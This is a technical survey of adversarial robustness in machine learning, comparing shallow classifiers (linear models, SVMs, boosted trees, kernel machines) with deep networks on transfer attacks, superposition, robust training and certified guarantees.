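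Ordinary decision-tree training tries many features and thresholds and takes the split that best separates the classes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, instead judge each split by how well it separates the classes after an attacker has moved every example by up to ε. Examples more than ε from the threshold stay on their side, but the attacker can put each of the others on either side.

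With 50 examples near the threshold, there are 2⁵⁰ ways to divide them between the two sides, so the program can't check them all. For boosted trees it checks only four cases: no example moves, all the nearby examples go left, all go right, or they all switch sides. It scores each split by the worst of the four results and chooses the split with the highest score. In one illustration with ten points, the ordinary split classifies 80% correctly, but an attacker can reduce this to 0% by moving every point across it. The robust split classifies 70% correctly with or without the attack.

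The table compares ordinary and robust boosted trees. The last two columns give the average ℓ∞ change needed to fool a model, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. "Search" means an attack that queries the model to look for the nearest boundary, and "exact" means the method of Kantchelian and colleagues.

| Task and attack | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: robust | Change needed: ordinary | Change needed: robust |
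|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits (search) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Clothing (search) | 90.3% | 90.3% | 0.049 | 0.156 |
| 2s and 6s (search) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 2s and 6s (exact) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| RNA sequences (exact) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Particle collisions (search) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |

On the digits, robust splitting raised the change needed to fool the trees about fivefold and barely reduced their accuracy. This is the easiest case for the method, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and the program can move a threshold to the middle without misclassifying anything. RNA sequences and particle collisions have features that vary continuously, so examples lie on both sides of any threshold. On those data, the method reduced accuracy by 5 to 8.5 points and raised the required change by only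 about 60%.

Kantchelian and colleagues had tried a different method, adversarial boosting. Each time their program added a tree to the ensemble, it also added to the training data altered images that fooled the existing trees. It added more than 11 million such images in total. The resulting ensemble was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels a lot, but Chen and colleagues found it easier to fool than an ordinary ensemble when they measured changes in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They suggest that the earliest trees, which the program built before it had any altered images, remained a weak point. Robust splitting accounts for attacks when building every tree, including the first.

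For the ordinary trees that separate 2s from 6s, the search found an average change of 0.168, while the true minimum was 0.064. An attack that many researchers would accept as strong overestimated the trees' robustness by a factor of 2.6. The exact method is too slow for the largest ensembles and handles only two classes, so nobody knows the size of the error for the ten-digit or clothing tasks.

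An error of that size could change how trees rank against the other models. Ordinary boosted trees needed an average change of 0.049 on the clothing images, or about 12/255. Yadav and colleagues' Laplacian ridge regression drops to 50% accuracy at roughly the same budget, while LeNet does so at about 5/255. If these figures are accurate, trees are about as hard to fool as kernel machines and much harder to fool than a convolutional network. But if the search overestimated the change by a factor of 2.6 here too, the trees' true figure would be about 5/255, the same as LeNet's.

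## Do the same crafted inputs fool shallow and deep classifiers?

Inputs crafted to fool one kind of classifier often fool the other, but rarely to the same degree in both directions. On handwritten digits, changes computed on a deep network fool linear classifiers much more often than random noise does. Changes computed on a linear classifier sometimes fool deep networks and sometimes do little better than noise, depending largely on how strongly the linear classifier's training penalised large weights.

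### Measuring transfer

In a transfer experiment, the researcher computes an attack on one classifier, the surrogate, and counts the errors that another, the target, makes on the altered inputs. The target would have made some of those errors on clean inputs and others under random noise of equal size. If it mislabels 5% of clean images, 8% of noisy ones and 30% of attacked ones, the crafted pattern accounts for about 22 percentage points. Hsain and colleagues transferred attacks from VGG16 to HOG classifiers, but their results were hard to interpret because they did not test the classifiers on random noise.

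The strength of the attack also matters, because a minimal perturbation moves an image just across the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly further away. Szegedy and colleagues trained neural networks on separate halves of the MNIST digits. The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise. Enlarging those changes by a little over half raised the success rate to 43%, compared with 2.8% for noise.

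### Linear classifiers and networks in 2013

The same paper tested transfer between linear and deep models. The table gives each target model's error rate on MNIST training digits, with the size of the changes measured as the root mean square over all pixels.

| Model attacked | Size of change | Linear, weak weight decay | Linear, moderate weight decay | Network, 100-unit layers | Network, 200-unit layers |
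|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Linear, moderate weight decay | 0.10 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 48.1% | 47.0% |
| Network, 100-unit layers | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 100% | 6.6% |
| Network, 200-unit layers | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.10 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 0% | 0% |
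| None (clean digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The linear classifier with moderate weight decay provides the clearest evidence that shallow and deep classifiers share a weakness. Input changes crafted to fool it also fooled the two networks 35.9% and 27.3% of the time, while noise of the same size fooled neither network.

Adversarial digits computed on the linear classifier with weak weight decay hardly affected the networks, but changes of about the same size computed on the networks raised that classifier's error rate from 6.7% to 28.9% or 38.2%, depending on the network. Adversarial digits computed on the linear classifier with strong weight decay fooled the networks almost half the time, although the changes were more than twice as large. That classifier misclassified 21.1% and 23.8% of the networks' adversarial digits, about the same as its 21.2% error rate on clean digits.

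### Do the models make the same mistake?

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether shallow classifiers give the same wrong labels as a deep maxout network, using digits that had fooled the deep network. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, its label matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network was also wrong, its label matched 54.3% of the time. Picking one of the nine wrong labels at random would produce a match about 11% of the time.

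They suggested that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Different samples of the data produce similar linear weights, so the same perturbations work on many models. They acknowledged that this doesn't explain every shared mistake. Models may also agree partly because certain digits look alike. A damaged 4, for example, resembles a 9 more than a 0. The agreement rate on noisy digits would have shown how much of the agreement comes from this resemblance.

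### Five kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and nearest neighbours, all trained on MNIST. They altered digits to fool each model, then tested those digits on all five models and on a majority vote of the five.

The highest error rate between different kinds of model was 91.43%, when the SVM was given digits crafted on logistic regression. The decision tree was the easiest target, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on the surrogate, the model used to craft the digits. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Both ranges include cases where the surrogate and target were the same kind of model, so the deep network's highest rate may not come from a shallow surrogate. Logistic regression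 was a better surrogate than the deep network against every target except the deep network itself. Combining the models by majority vote gave limited protection, as digits crafted on logistic regression still fooled the vote 44.14% of the time.

The low rates are hard to interpret because the attacks differed in size. Papernot and colleagues matched the average change for most surrogates, but their attack on the decision tree made changes about a tenth as large, so the digits it altered would probably have transferred poorly in any case. The matrix also includes no test with random noise. The other attacks were large, with FGSM changing each pixel by 0.25, and some targets might have made many errors under random noise of that size.

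An attacker can use a simple surrogate to fool a classifier of unknown type. Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST to Amazon's machine-learning service, which trained a classifier without revealing its type. They used 800 queries to label training data for a logistic regression surrogate, and the resulting attack (ε = 0.3) made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96.19% of the digits. Amazon's classifier turned out to be a logistic regression too, which probably helped. A similar attack reached 88.94% on the service run by Google, which hadn't disclosed its method.

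### Why a shared direction must exist

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that some transfer is unavoidable. In the paper, a direction is adversarial for an input if moving far enough along it changes the label.

Suppose that a linear classifier can separate the training examples xᵢ, with labels yᵢ = ±1, without error. Let w* be the weights of the classifier with the widest margin. Standard SVM theory says that w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other linear classifier w·x + b that labels every training example correctly,

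w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0.

Adding b changes nothing because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, and the result is positive because yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive for every correctly labelled example. Moving a positive example along −w* therefore lowers its score under all of these classifiers, and moving it far enough changes the label each one gives it. Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers that learn from separate samples and make some errors. If both are confident and correct on most of their examples, and the samples are large, one direction very probably fools both on much of the data.

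They also prove a result for networks with nonnegative final-layer weights and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs max(0, w·x + b). The inputs that such a network classifies as negative form a convex region, one with no dents or holes. Let v be the step from a negative training example to a positive one. If any input in the region could move along v forever without leaving, convexity would imply that the negative example could too. But a single step takes that example to the positive one, which is outside the region. Moving far enough along v therefore changes the label of every input in the negative class, for every such network that fits the training data. The same is true for linear classifiers, whose negative class is also convex. The direction w* has no such guarantee against the networks.

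These theorems mostly describe which direction to move an input and give little information about how far. If the negative example is a 3 and the positive example is a 7, moving far enough along v turns the 3 into a 7, so the true class changes too. Even when a shared direction exists, changes small enough for people to overlook need not transfer.

Charles and colleagues also trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks on random sets of 10,000 digits. Changes computed on the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than noise did. Changes computed on the SVMs fooled other SVMs easily but fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did.

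### Gradient alignment and simple surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation for this uneven pattern. For a small Euclidean perturbation of size ε, computed on the surrogate, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack has cos θ = 1. If the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack raises the loss by 30% as much, so it needs about 3.3 times the budget to have the same effect. A random direction in a 784-pixel image typically has a cosine of about 0.036 in size, so even this modest alignment makes a crafted change roughly eight times as effective as noise.

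The surrogate's complexity also affects how well an attack transfers to the target. A weakly regularised model's loss has many bumps that depend on which examples it was trained on, so an attack may exploit a bump the target doesn't have. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s with linear, kernel and neural surrogates, and added random forests as targets. Within each family, the strongly regularised version was usually the better surrogate, and it still worked well with only a fifth of the training data.

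Among the models attacked directly, the strongly regularised version was also harder to fool, because its gradients were smaller. In Szegedy and colleagues' table, strong weight decay likewise made the linear classifier harder to fool and made inputs crafted on it better at fooling other models. Regularisation may also be one reason why inputs crafted on linear classifiers fooled networks in that table but barely beat noise in Charles and colleagues' tests.

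Decision trees can be vulnerable to transferred attacks because ordinary training often puts their thresholds very close to the data. In one of Demontis and colleagues' random forests, a split labelled a digit 8 if one pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A change spread over the whole image will cross many of these thresholds, whichever model it was designed to fool. The forests were much more robust in an experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to an app and so was unlikely to affect every tree.

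### Simple surrogates against language models

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested whether inputs crafted to fool simple surrogate models also fool language models. The task was to classify a connection as normal or as a particular type of attack, based on a record of its network traffic. A program converted the numbers in each record into text for the language models, which were open models with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters.

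The attacker could change only features under the sender's control, such as the number of bytes sent, and never queried the target, a language model. Li computed the changes with PGD on three surrogate models and measured the success rate, which is the share of correctly classified records that the language model got wrong after the changes. Over eight pairs of model and dataset, and budgets of 5%, 15% and 30% of each feature's range, the average success rate was 0.505 with logistic regression as the surrogate, 0.501 with XGBoost and 0.496 with a neural network.

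Li also tested random changes with the same budget on one model, Llama 3 8B, and on both datasets they achieved at least 70% of the success rate of changes computed on XGBoost. On one dataset, the XGBoost changes succeeded at a rate of 0.607 and the random ones at 0.452. On the other, the rates were 0.126 and 0.089. When the program wrote the records in JSON instead, random changes did as well as the crafted ones or better. Li didn't report a random test for the logistic regression surrogate, so we don't know how much of its 0.505 success rate reflects a weakness it shares with the language model.

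A conventional neural network that read the same records as numbers was much harder to fool with changes computed on XGBoost. The success rate was between 0.009 and 0.064 on four of the five datasets and 0.222 on the fifth. Part of the language models' weakness may therefore come from reading numbers as text. Some of the altered values were also unrealistic, such as fractional packet counts. On one dataset, rounding them to whole numbers cut the success rate by 22% to 26% at budgets of 15% or more.

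### Is the cause in the data or in the hidden layers?

Hidden layers can't fully explain why crafted inputs fool classifiers, because models without hidden layers are also vulnerable. The table compares four explanations on this point.

| Explanation | Source of the weakness | Does it cover a linear classifier on raw pixels? | Why attacks would transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Many small effects add up | Yes, if ordinary scores are small enough | Models learn similar weights |
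| Boundary tilting | The boundary passes close to the data | Yes | Only if the boundaries tilt in similar directions |
| Non-robust features | The data contain predictive but fragile patterns | Yes | Models learn the same patterns |
| Superposition | A layer represents more features than it has neurons | No | Layers arrange their features in similar ways |

A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label in natural data but that an attacker can reverse without people noticing. One example is the faint brightness difference between vertical and horizontal lines in Fawzi and colleagues' images. A linear classifier learns to rely on this difference as readily as any network could.

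The best-known evidence for this view is a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. They made faint changes to training images so that a network would give them a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the images to match. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered slightly towards "cat" and labelled "cat". To a person, such a training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it could classify unaltered images correctly, so the faint changes must have carried real information about the classes.

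*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) accepts the result but suggests that the changes activate overlapping combinations of useful circuits inside the first network, and that the second network learns from those combinations. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) objects that fragility also depends on how a network represents a pattern, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Both replies are about networks, and neither gives a reason to doubt that fragile patterns in the data can mislead a linear classifier.

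### Superposition

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must let some of them overlap. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features.

Interference is the sum of the small effects that overlapping features have on a feature's reading. Suppose that the "wheel" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An ordinary photograph might fully activate three of them, which adds 0.3 to the "wheel" reading. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0. An attack on a linear classifier also adds up small effects, but here they add up inside the network.

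In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to apply this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis confirmed the pattern in networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units, except at one particular arrangement of features. They also showed that adversarial training reduced superposition.

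Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody can yet measure or control superposition there. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into features. These reconstructed the activity more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. Images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did, but images altered by FGSM activated only 2% more.

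Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This lets them calculate whether a change to the input alters the correct label. When the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, PGD found adversarial examples in directions close to those predicted from the resulting overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Since every input value in this task is real evidence for a class, fragile patterns in the data can't have caused the errors.

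The task also shows when superposition leads to transfer. Networks with different random starting points arranged their features alike when the inputs tended to occur together in a fixed pattern, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were unrelated, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred.

The main version of this network has no nonlinear steps, so its two linear layers compute the same function as a single linear classifier. Its vulnerability therefore comes from compressing the classes through a narrow middle layer and doesn't require depth in the usual sense. An ordinary linear digit classifier has 784 inputs and at most ten classes, so it doesn't have to compress them. One that separates 3s from 7s has a single set of weights, with no other class to interfere with, so superposition can't explain why it is easy to fool.

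Superposition also doesn't explain all adversarial examples in deep networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, deep networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compared each successful attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps in the final layer. The correlation was 0.89 when that layer received only two dimensions, but this bottleneck also cut accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

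### What depth seems to add

The clearest weakness that linear and deep models share is sensitivity to the broad patterns a well-regularised linear classifier learns. Changes designed to fool such a classifier also fooled Szegedy and colleagues' networks, but noise of the same size didn't. Linearity and non-robust features can each explain this.

Deep networks also have weak points that linear surrogates tend to miss. Superposition may cause some of them, although any model that compresses its features could have the same problem. It is unknown how much of deep networks' vulnerability is shared with linear models, and nearly all the comparisons that include linear models use handwritten digits and changes large enough to see. A more direct test would split a deep network's adversarial perturbation into the part that lies along a regularised linear classifier's gradient and the part at right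 angles to it, scale both to the same size, and measure how often each one fools the network.

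## How far can a shallow classifier be hardened?

A short formula gives the damage that the worst attack within a perturbation budget does to a linear classifier, so engineers can train against that attack without running it. This makes it easy to reach a linear classifier's maximum robustness, but on difficult tasks that maximum is low. On CIFAR-10, the best deep networks are more accurate on attacked photographs than a linear SVM on HOG features is on unaltered ones.

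### Training against the worst case

For an example x with label y = ±1, an SVM's hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It never rises as the score moves towards the correct side, so the worst attack is the one that pushes the score furthest the other way. In the ℓ∞ norm, the furthest it can push is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁).

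With the formula, training doesn't need to search for new attacks at every step, as a deep network's adversarial training does. The training problem also stays convex. The score is linear in w and b, the sum of absolute weights is convex, and adding convex functions or taking the larger of one and zero preserves convexity.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the equivalent for logistic regression, log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)). (Their printed formula has the right sign only for positive examples.) They stress that this differs from ordinary L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss however well the model classifies the examples. In the robust hinge loss, the penalty stops counting for an example once its score is at least 1 + ε‖w‖₁ on the correct side. However, the difference may appear late in training or not at all. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*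 (2018) reports that with ε = 0.25, logistic regression spends much of its training in the region where the two penalties act alike.

### When a useful feature isn't worth keeping

Suppose a classifier has two features. The first equals the label (1 or −1) for 90% of the examples in each class and equals its negative for the rest. The second is 0.1 for every positive example and −0.1 for every negative one, so it predicts the label perfectly.

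The smallest weights that bring the ordinary hinge loss to zero are 0 for the first feature and 10 for the second. This classifier is 100% accurate, and every example has a score of 1 on the correct side. But an attacker with ε = 0.2 can move any score by 2, enough to flip every prediction.

In robust training, each unit of weight on the second feature moves the score 0.1 toward the correct side but lets the attacker move it back by 0.2. Any weight on this feature therefore raises the worst-case loss, so its best weight is zero. The best weight for the first feature is 1.25. The resulting classifier is 90% accurate both with and without the attack.

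The outcome depends on how large a feature is relative to the attacker's budget, ε. If the second feature were ±0.3 instead of ±0.1, the attacker could no longer cancel it, and the classifier could rely on it alone. In general, a feature gets nonzero weight only if the average of y times its value, over the examples that still have a positive loss, is larger than ε in absolute value.

### Regularisation as robustness

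Ordinary regularisation already provides some protection of this kind. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagined an adversary who disturbs the training examples and has a single budget c to divide among them. If no linear classifier separates the classes without error, the highest total loss the adversary can cause is exactly

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + c‖w‖₂,

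when the budget limits the summed Euclidean lengths of the disturbances. This is the regularised loss of a standard SVM, except that the usual version squares the norm, which amounts to a different choice of c.

Moving an example by some distance raises its loss by at most ‖w‖₂ times that distance, so an adversary with a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖₂ to the total loss. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, which always exists because the classes overlap.

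An evasion attacker is much stronger than this adversary because the attacker gets a new budget for every input. With 10,000 training examples and a total budget of c = 10, the adversary could move one example by 10 or every example by 0.001. Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for every example too pessimistic, which is reasonable for random noise but not for spam, since a spammer can alter every email.

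Robust training is equivalent to plain regularisation with a large constant when all m examples have a positive loss, because the robust loss is then the ordinary loss plus mε times the norm of the weights. Tanay and Griffin's strongly regularised SVMs, whose boundaries hardly tilted, met this condition.

Xu and colleagues extend the result to kernel machines, where the adversary changes examples in the space the kernel defines instead of changing their pixels. They also bound how far a change to the input can move an example in that space. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, a Euclidean change of length ‖δ‖ therefore moves the score f(x) by at most ‖f‖·‖δ‖/σ, where ‖f‖ is the norm that regularisation penalises. So no attack smaller than σ|f(x)|/‖f‖ can change the label. Flat gradients can distort the results of the gradient attacks on Yadav and colleagues' kernel machines, but they don't affect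 this calculation. However, the guaranteed distance may be much smaller than the smallest change that would actually flip the label.

### Should the weights be even or sparse?

The best penalty depends on what the attacker can do. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applied Xu and colleagues' result to three kinds of limit on the attacker's changes.

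| What the budget limits | Most the score can change | What the penalty does to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all the changes (ℓ1) | ε × the largest absolute weight | Makes them even |
| The Euclidean length (ℓ2) | ε‖w‖₂ | Shrinks them, as in a standard SVM |
| The largest single change (ℓ∞) | ε × the sum of the absolute weights | Sets many of them to zero |

Suppose one malware detector gives a weight of 1 to a single strong feature with value 1. Another gives a weight of 0.02 to each of 100 weaker features, all with value 0.5. Both produce a score of 1. An attacker who can erase one feature reduces the first score to 0 but the second only to 0.99. An attacker who can lower every feature by 0.1 takes 0.1 off the first score and 0.2 off the second. Spreading weight evenly over many features therefore helps against a few large changes, but sparse weights are better against many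 small ones.

*Robust Linear Regression* (2023) shows that when a model predicts a number instead of a label, the gap between attacks measured in different norms grows quickly with the number of features the model uses. If s features have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0, an attack of strength r adds s²r² to the expected squared error in the ℓ∞ norm, sr² in the Euclidean norm and r² in the ℓ1 norm. With 100 such features, the ℓ∞ attack adds 10,000 times as much error as the ℓ1 attack.

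A spam or malware classifier is usually harder to fool if its weights are even, because changing a few words or functions is easier than changing them all. In Demontis and colleagues' tests on spam and malicious PDF files, the SVM that penalised only the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. But evenness matters only among weights the attacker can exploit. The PDF attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and one SVM was harder to fool than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even.

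The same group tested a simpler way to spread the weights on Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from yes-or-no features, such as whether an app asks permission to send text messages. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) set an upper and a lower limit for every weight and moved back any weight that a training step took past its limit. They called the result Sec-SVM.

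The detectors used thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless apps. Against an attacker who knew every weight, the standard SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes to each malicious app, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after 15. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard SVM. On average, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so each change helped the attacker less.

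Sec-SVM also forced the attacker to remove features more often than add them, which is harder because removing code may break the app. But with enough changes, a malicious app can have nearly the same features as a harmless one, and then no training method can tell them apart without better features.

These limits address the weakness that Lowd and Meek found in logistic regression, which gave a few words very large weights. They are less strict than requiring non-negative weights, because harmless features can still count in an app's favour.

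### Guarantees against word substitutions

Bags of words also make it easy to find the worst attack that replaces words with synonyms. If a linear classifier adds up a weight for every word, the attacker can choose the best substitute for each word separately:

lowest possible score = b + Σᵢ (smallest weight among word i and its allowed substitutes).

Suppose a positive film review contains "best", with a weight of 1.5, and "funny", with a weight of 0.8, and the bias b is −1. The score is 1.3. If the lowest-weighted substitutes are "finest" (0.9) and "comical" (0.2), the lowest possible score is 0.1, which proves that no combination of substitutes can make the classifier label the review negative. A 100-word text with eight substitutes for each word has about 10⁹⁵ versions, but the program only has to look up 900 weights to find the lowest score.

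The shortcut can fail if the classifier records only whether a word is present, because two words replaced by the same synonym would count only once. The shortcut also fails if the word counts are rescaled to a fixed total length.

For networks, such an exact calculation is usually out of reach, but an approximate one can still give a guarantee. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bound propagation. For each number in a word's embedding, the program records the lowest and highest value across the allowed substitutes. It then works out the range of possible outputs for every layer in turn. For a linear step with weights aⱼ and inputs between lⱼ and uⱼ, the output can move up or down from its midpoint by

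½ Σⱼ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ).

This is the ε‖w‖₁ formula with a separate budget for each input. The final range always includes the true worst case, but it may be too wide because it also allows combinations of values that no text would produce. Jia and colleagues trained their models to keep the worst loss in this range low.

They tested three models on IMDB film reviews. Their "bag-of-words" model ignores word order, but it isn't a shallow classifier, because it averages learned word vectors and passes the average through a two-layer network. In the table, "attacked" is accuracy against a search for harmful substitutions, and "certified" is the share of reviews for which the method proves that no allowed substitution can cause an error. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

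| Training | Bag of words: attacked | Bag of words: certified | Convolutional: attacked | Convolutional: certified | LSTM: attacked | LSTM: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With random substitutions added | 34.6% | 3.5% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% | 75.0% | 74.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% |

After ordinary training, ignoring word order gave almost no protection. After certified training, the bag-of-words model, the simplest of the three, was more robust than the LSTM but less robust than the convolutional network. Certified training also lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it lowered a bag-of-words model's clean accuracy from 83% to 79% but raised its accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 75.0%.

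A simpler defence would be to treat all words that can replace one another as a single word. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms would then merge 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including both "excellent" and "terrible".

Later work provided guarantees for already trained networks. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) found words in some IMDB reviews that could be replaced by any other word without changing a convolutional network's label. Neither result covers added words, and Jia and colleagues' certificates don't cover misspellings either, so an attacker could still use the methods that defeat spam filters.

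### The capacity argument

Exact formulas don't help if no classifier of the chosen kind can withstand the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argues that robust classification requires more capacity, meaning the ability to represent complicated boundaries. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but if an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square, the boundary has to separate the squares and may have to bend around them.

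Mądry and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing size on handwritten digits altered by PGD attacks with ε = 0.3. The smallest networks gave every digit the same label, although they learned the task well when trained without attacks. Larger networks learned to resist the attacks, and the largest in their main tests was 98.8% accurate on clean digits and 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack.

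Making a network larger may not be enough to harden it. Sun and colleagues found that wider networks resisted gradient attacks better but did no better against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model. They concluded that greater capacity doesn't make a network truly robust. Mądry and colleagues' main claim is narrower, that a network needs capacity to benefit from training against strong attacks.

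The argument applies fully to linear classifiers, and we can calculate when they collapse as the small networks did. With two equally common classes and all the weights at zero, every example has a positive loss. By the rule from the two-feature example, a pixel then gets a nonzero weight only if its average value differs between the classes by more than 2ε. If no pixel meets this condition, the robust hinge loss is lowest with all the weights at zero, and the classifier gives every image the same label.

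For photographs, even a small budget can make zero weights the best solution. If the average images of two classes never differ by more than 0.06 at any pixel, a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is enough. A better training method can't help, because the training problem is convex. The designer could add features such as products of pixels, which made Fawzi and colleagues' quadratic classifier robust on images of lines. But an attacker who edits pixels can't change those products independently, so the simple formula no longer gives the exact worst case.

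A kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, by contrast, can fit any labelling of distinct training examples, so its capacity grows with the data. Yadav and colleagues' adversarially trained kernel machine kept most of its accuracy on handwritten characters, which is further evidence that shallow models don't always lack capacity. But extra capacity doesn't make pixel-by-pixel comparison work better on photographs.

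Deep networks have become much more robust on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' best network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a network from 2023 at 70.69%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that network fifth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, so the current best is above 70%. The linear SVM in Hsain and colleagues' best HOG configuration reached 49.7% on clean images. Other fixed features may do better, but robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a shallow classifier would first need much higher clean accuracy to match the best deep networks.

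The leaderboard supports the capacity argument only in part. The top network is very large, with 94 layers, but the fifth-placed network has the same architecture as the one in 43rd place, so training matters too. Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial loss even when it compared networks with the same architecture.

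### Measuring a weakness and removing it

For a two-class linear classifier, anyone who knows the weights can calculate robust accuracy exactly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs whose score is on the correct side of the decision threshold by more than ε‖w‖₁. No attack within the same budget can lower this figure, whereas a better attack might lower the figures for deep networks.

Knowing a filter's exact robust accuracy helps people decide whether it is safe to use, but the filter can still be weak. A network that scores 70% against today's attacks is far more useful than a classifier whose robust accuracy is known to be exactly 10%, even if the network's true robust accuracy is somewhat lower.

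## Do shallow classifiers rely on surface cues that deep networks avoid?

Both kinds of classifier learn surface cues, patterns that often accompany a label but aren't part of its meaning, such as the water around a boat. In the best-known comparison, a shallow classifier recognised some horses by a copyright mark that a deep network ignored. Later work found deep networks that respond to the same mark, and many image networks depend heavily on small local patterns. However, a shallow classifier that uses a bag of features can't represent some distinctions at all, whereas a deep network can usually represent them but may not use them.

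### A copyright mark on the horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compares a shallow and a deep classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The shallow classifier uses Fisher vectors, a refined version of the bag of visual words. It compares an image's SIFT descriptors with 256 typical ones and records the average and spread of their deviations from each, rather than assigning each descriptor to its nearest visual word. A linear SVM then scores the result. For the deep classifier, the researchers took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC.

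The deep network had a mean average precision of 72% over all 20 classes, and the Fisher-vector classifier had 60%. They scored almost the same on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

To see how each classifier reached its scores, Bach and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score f(x) among the pixels so that

f(x) = Σ Rₚ, summed over all pixels p.

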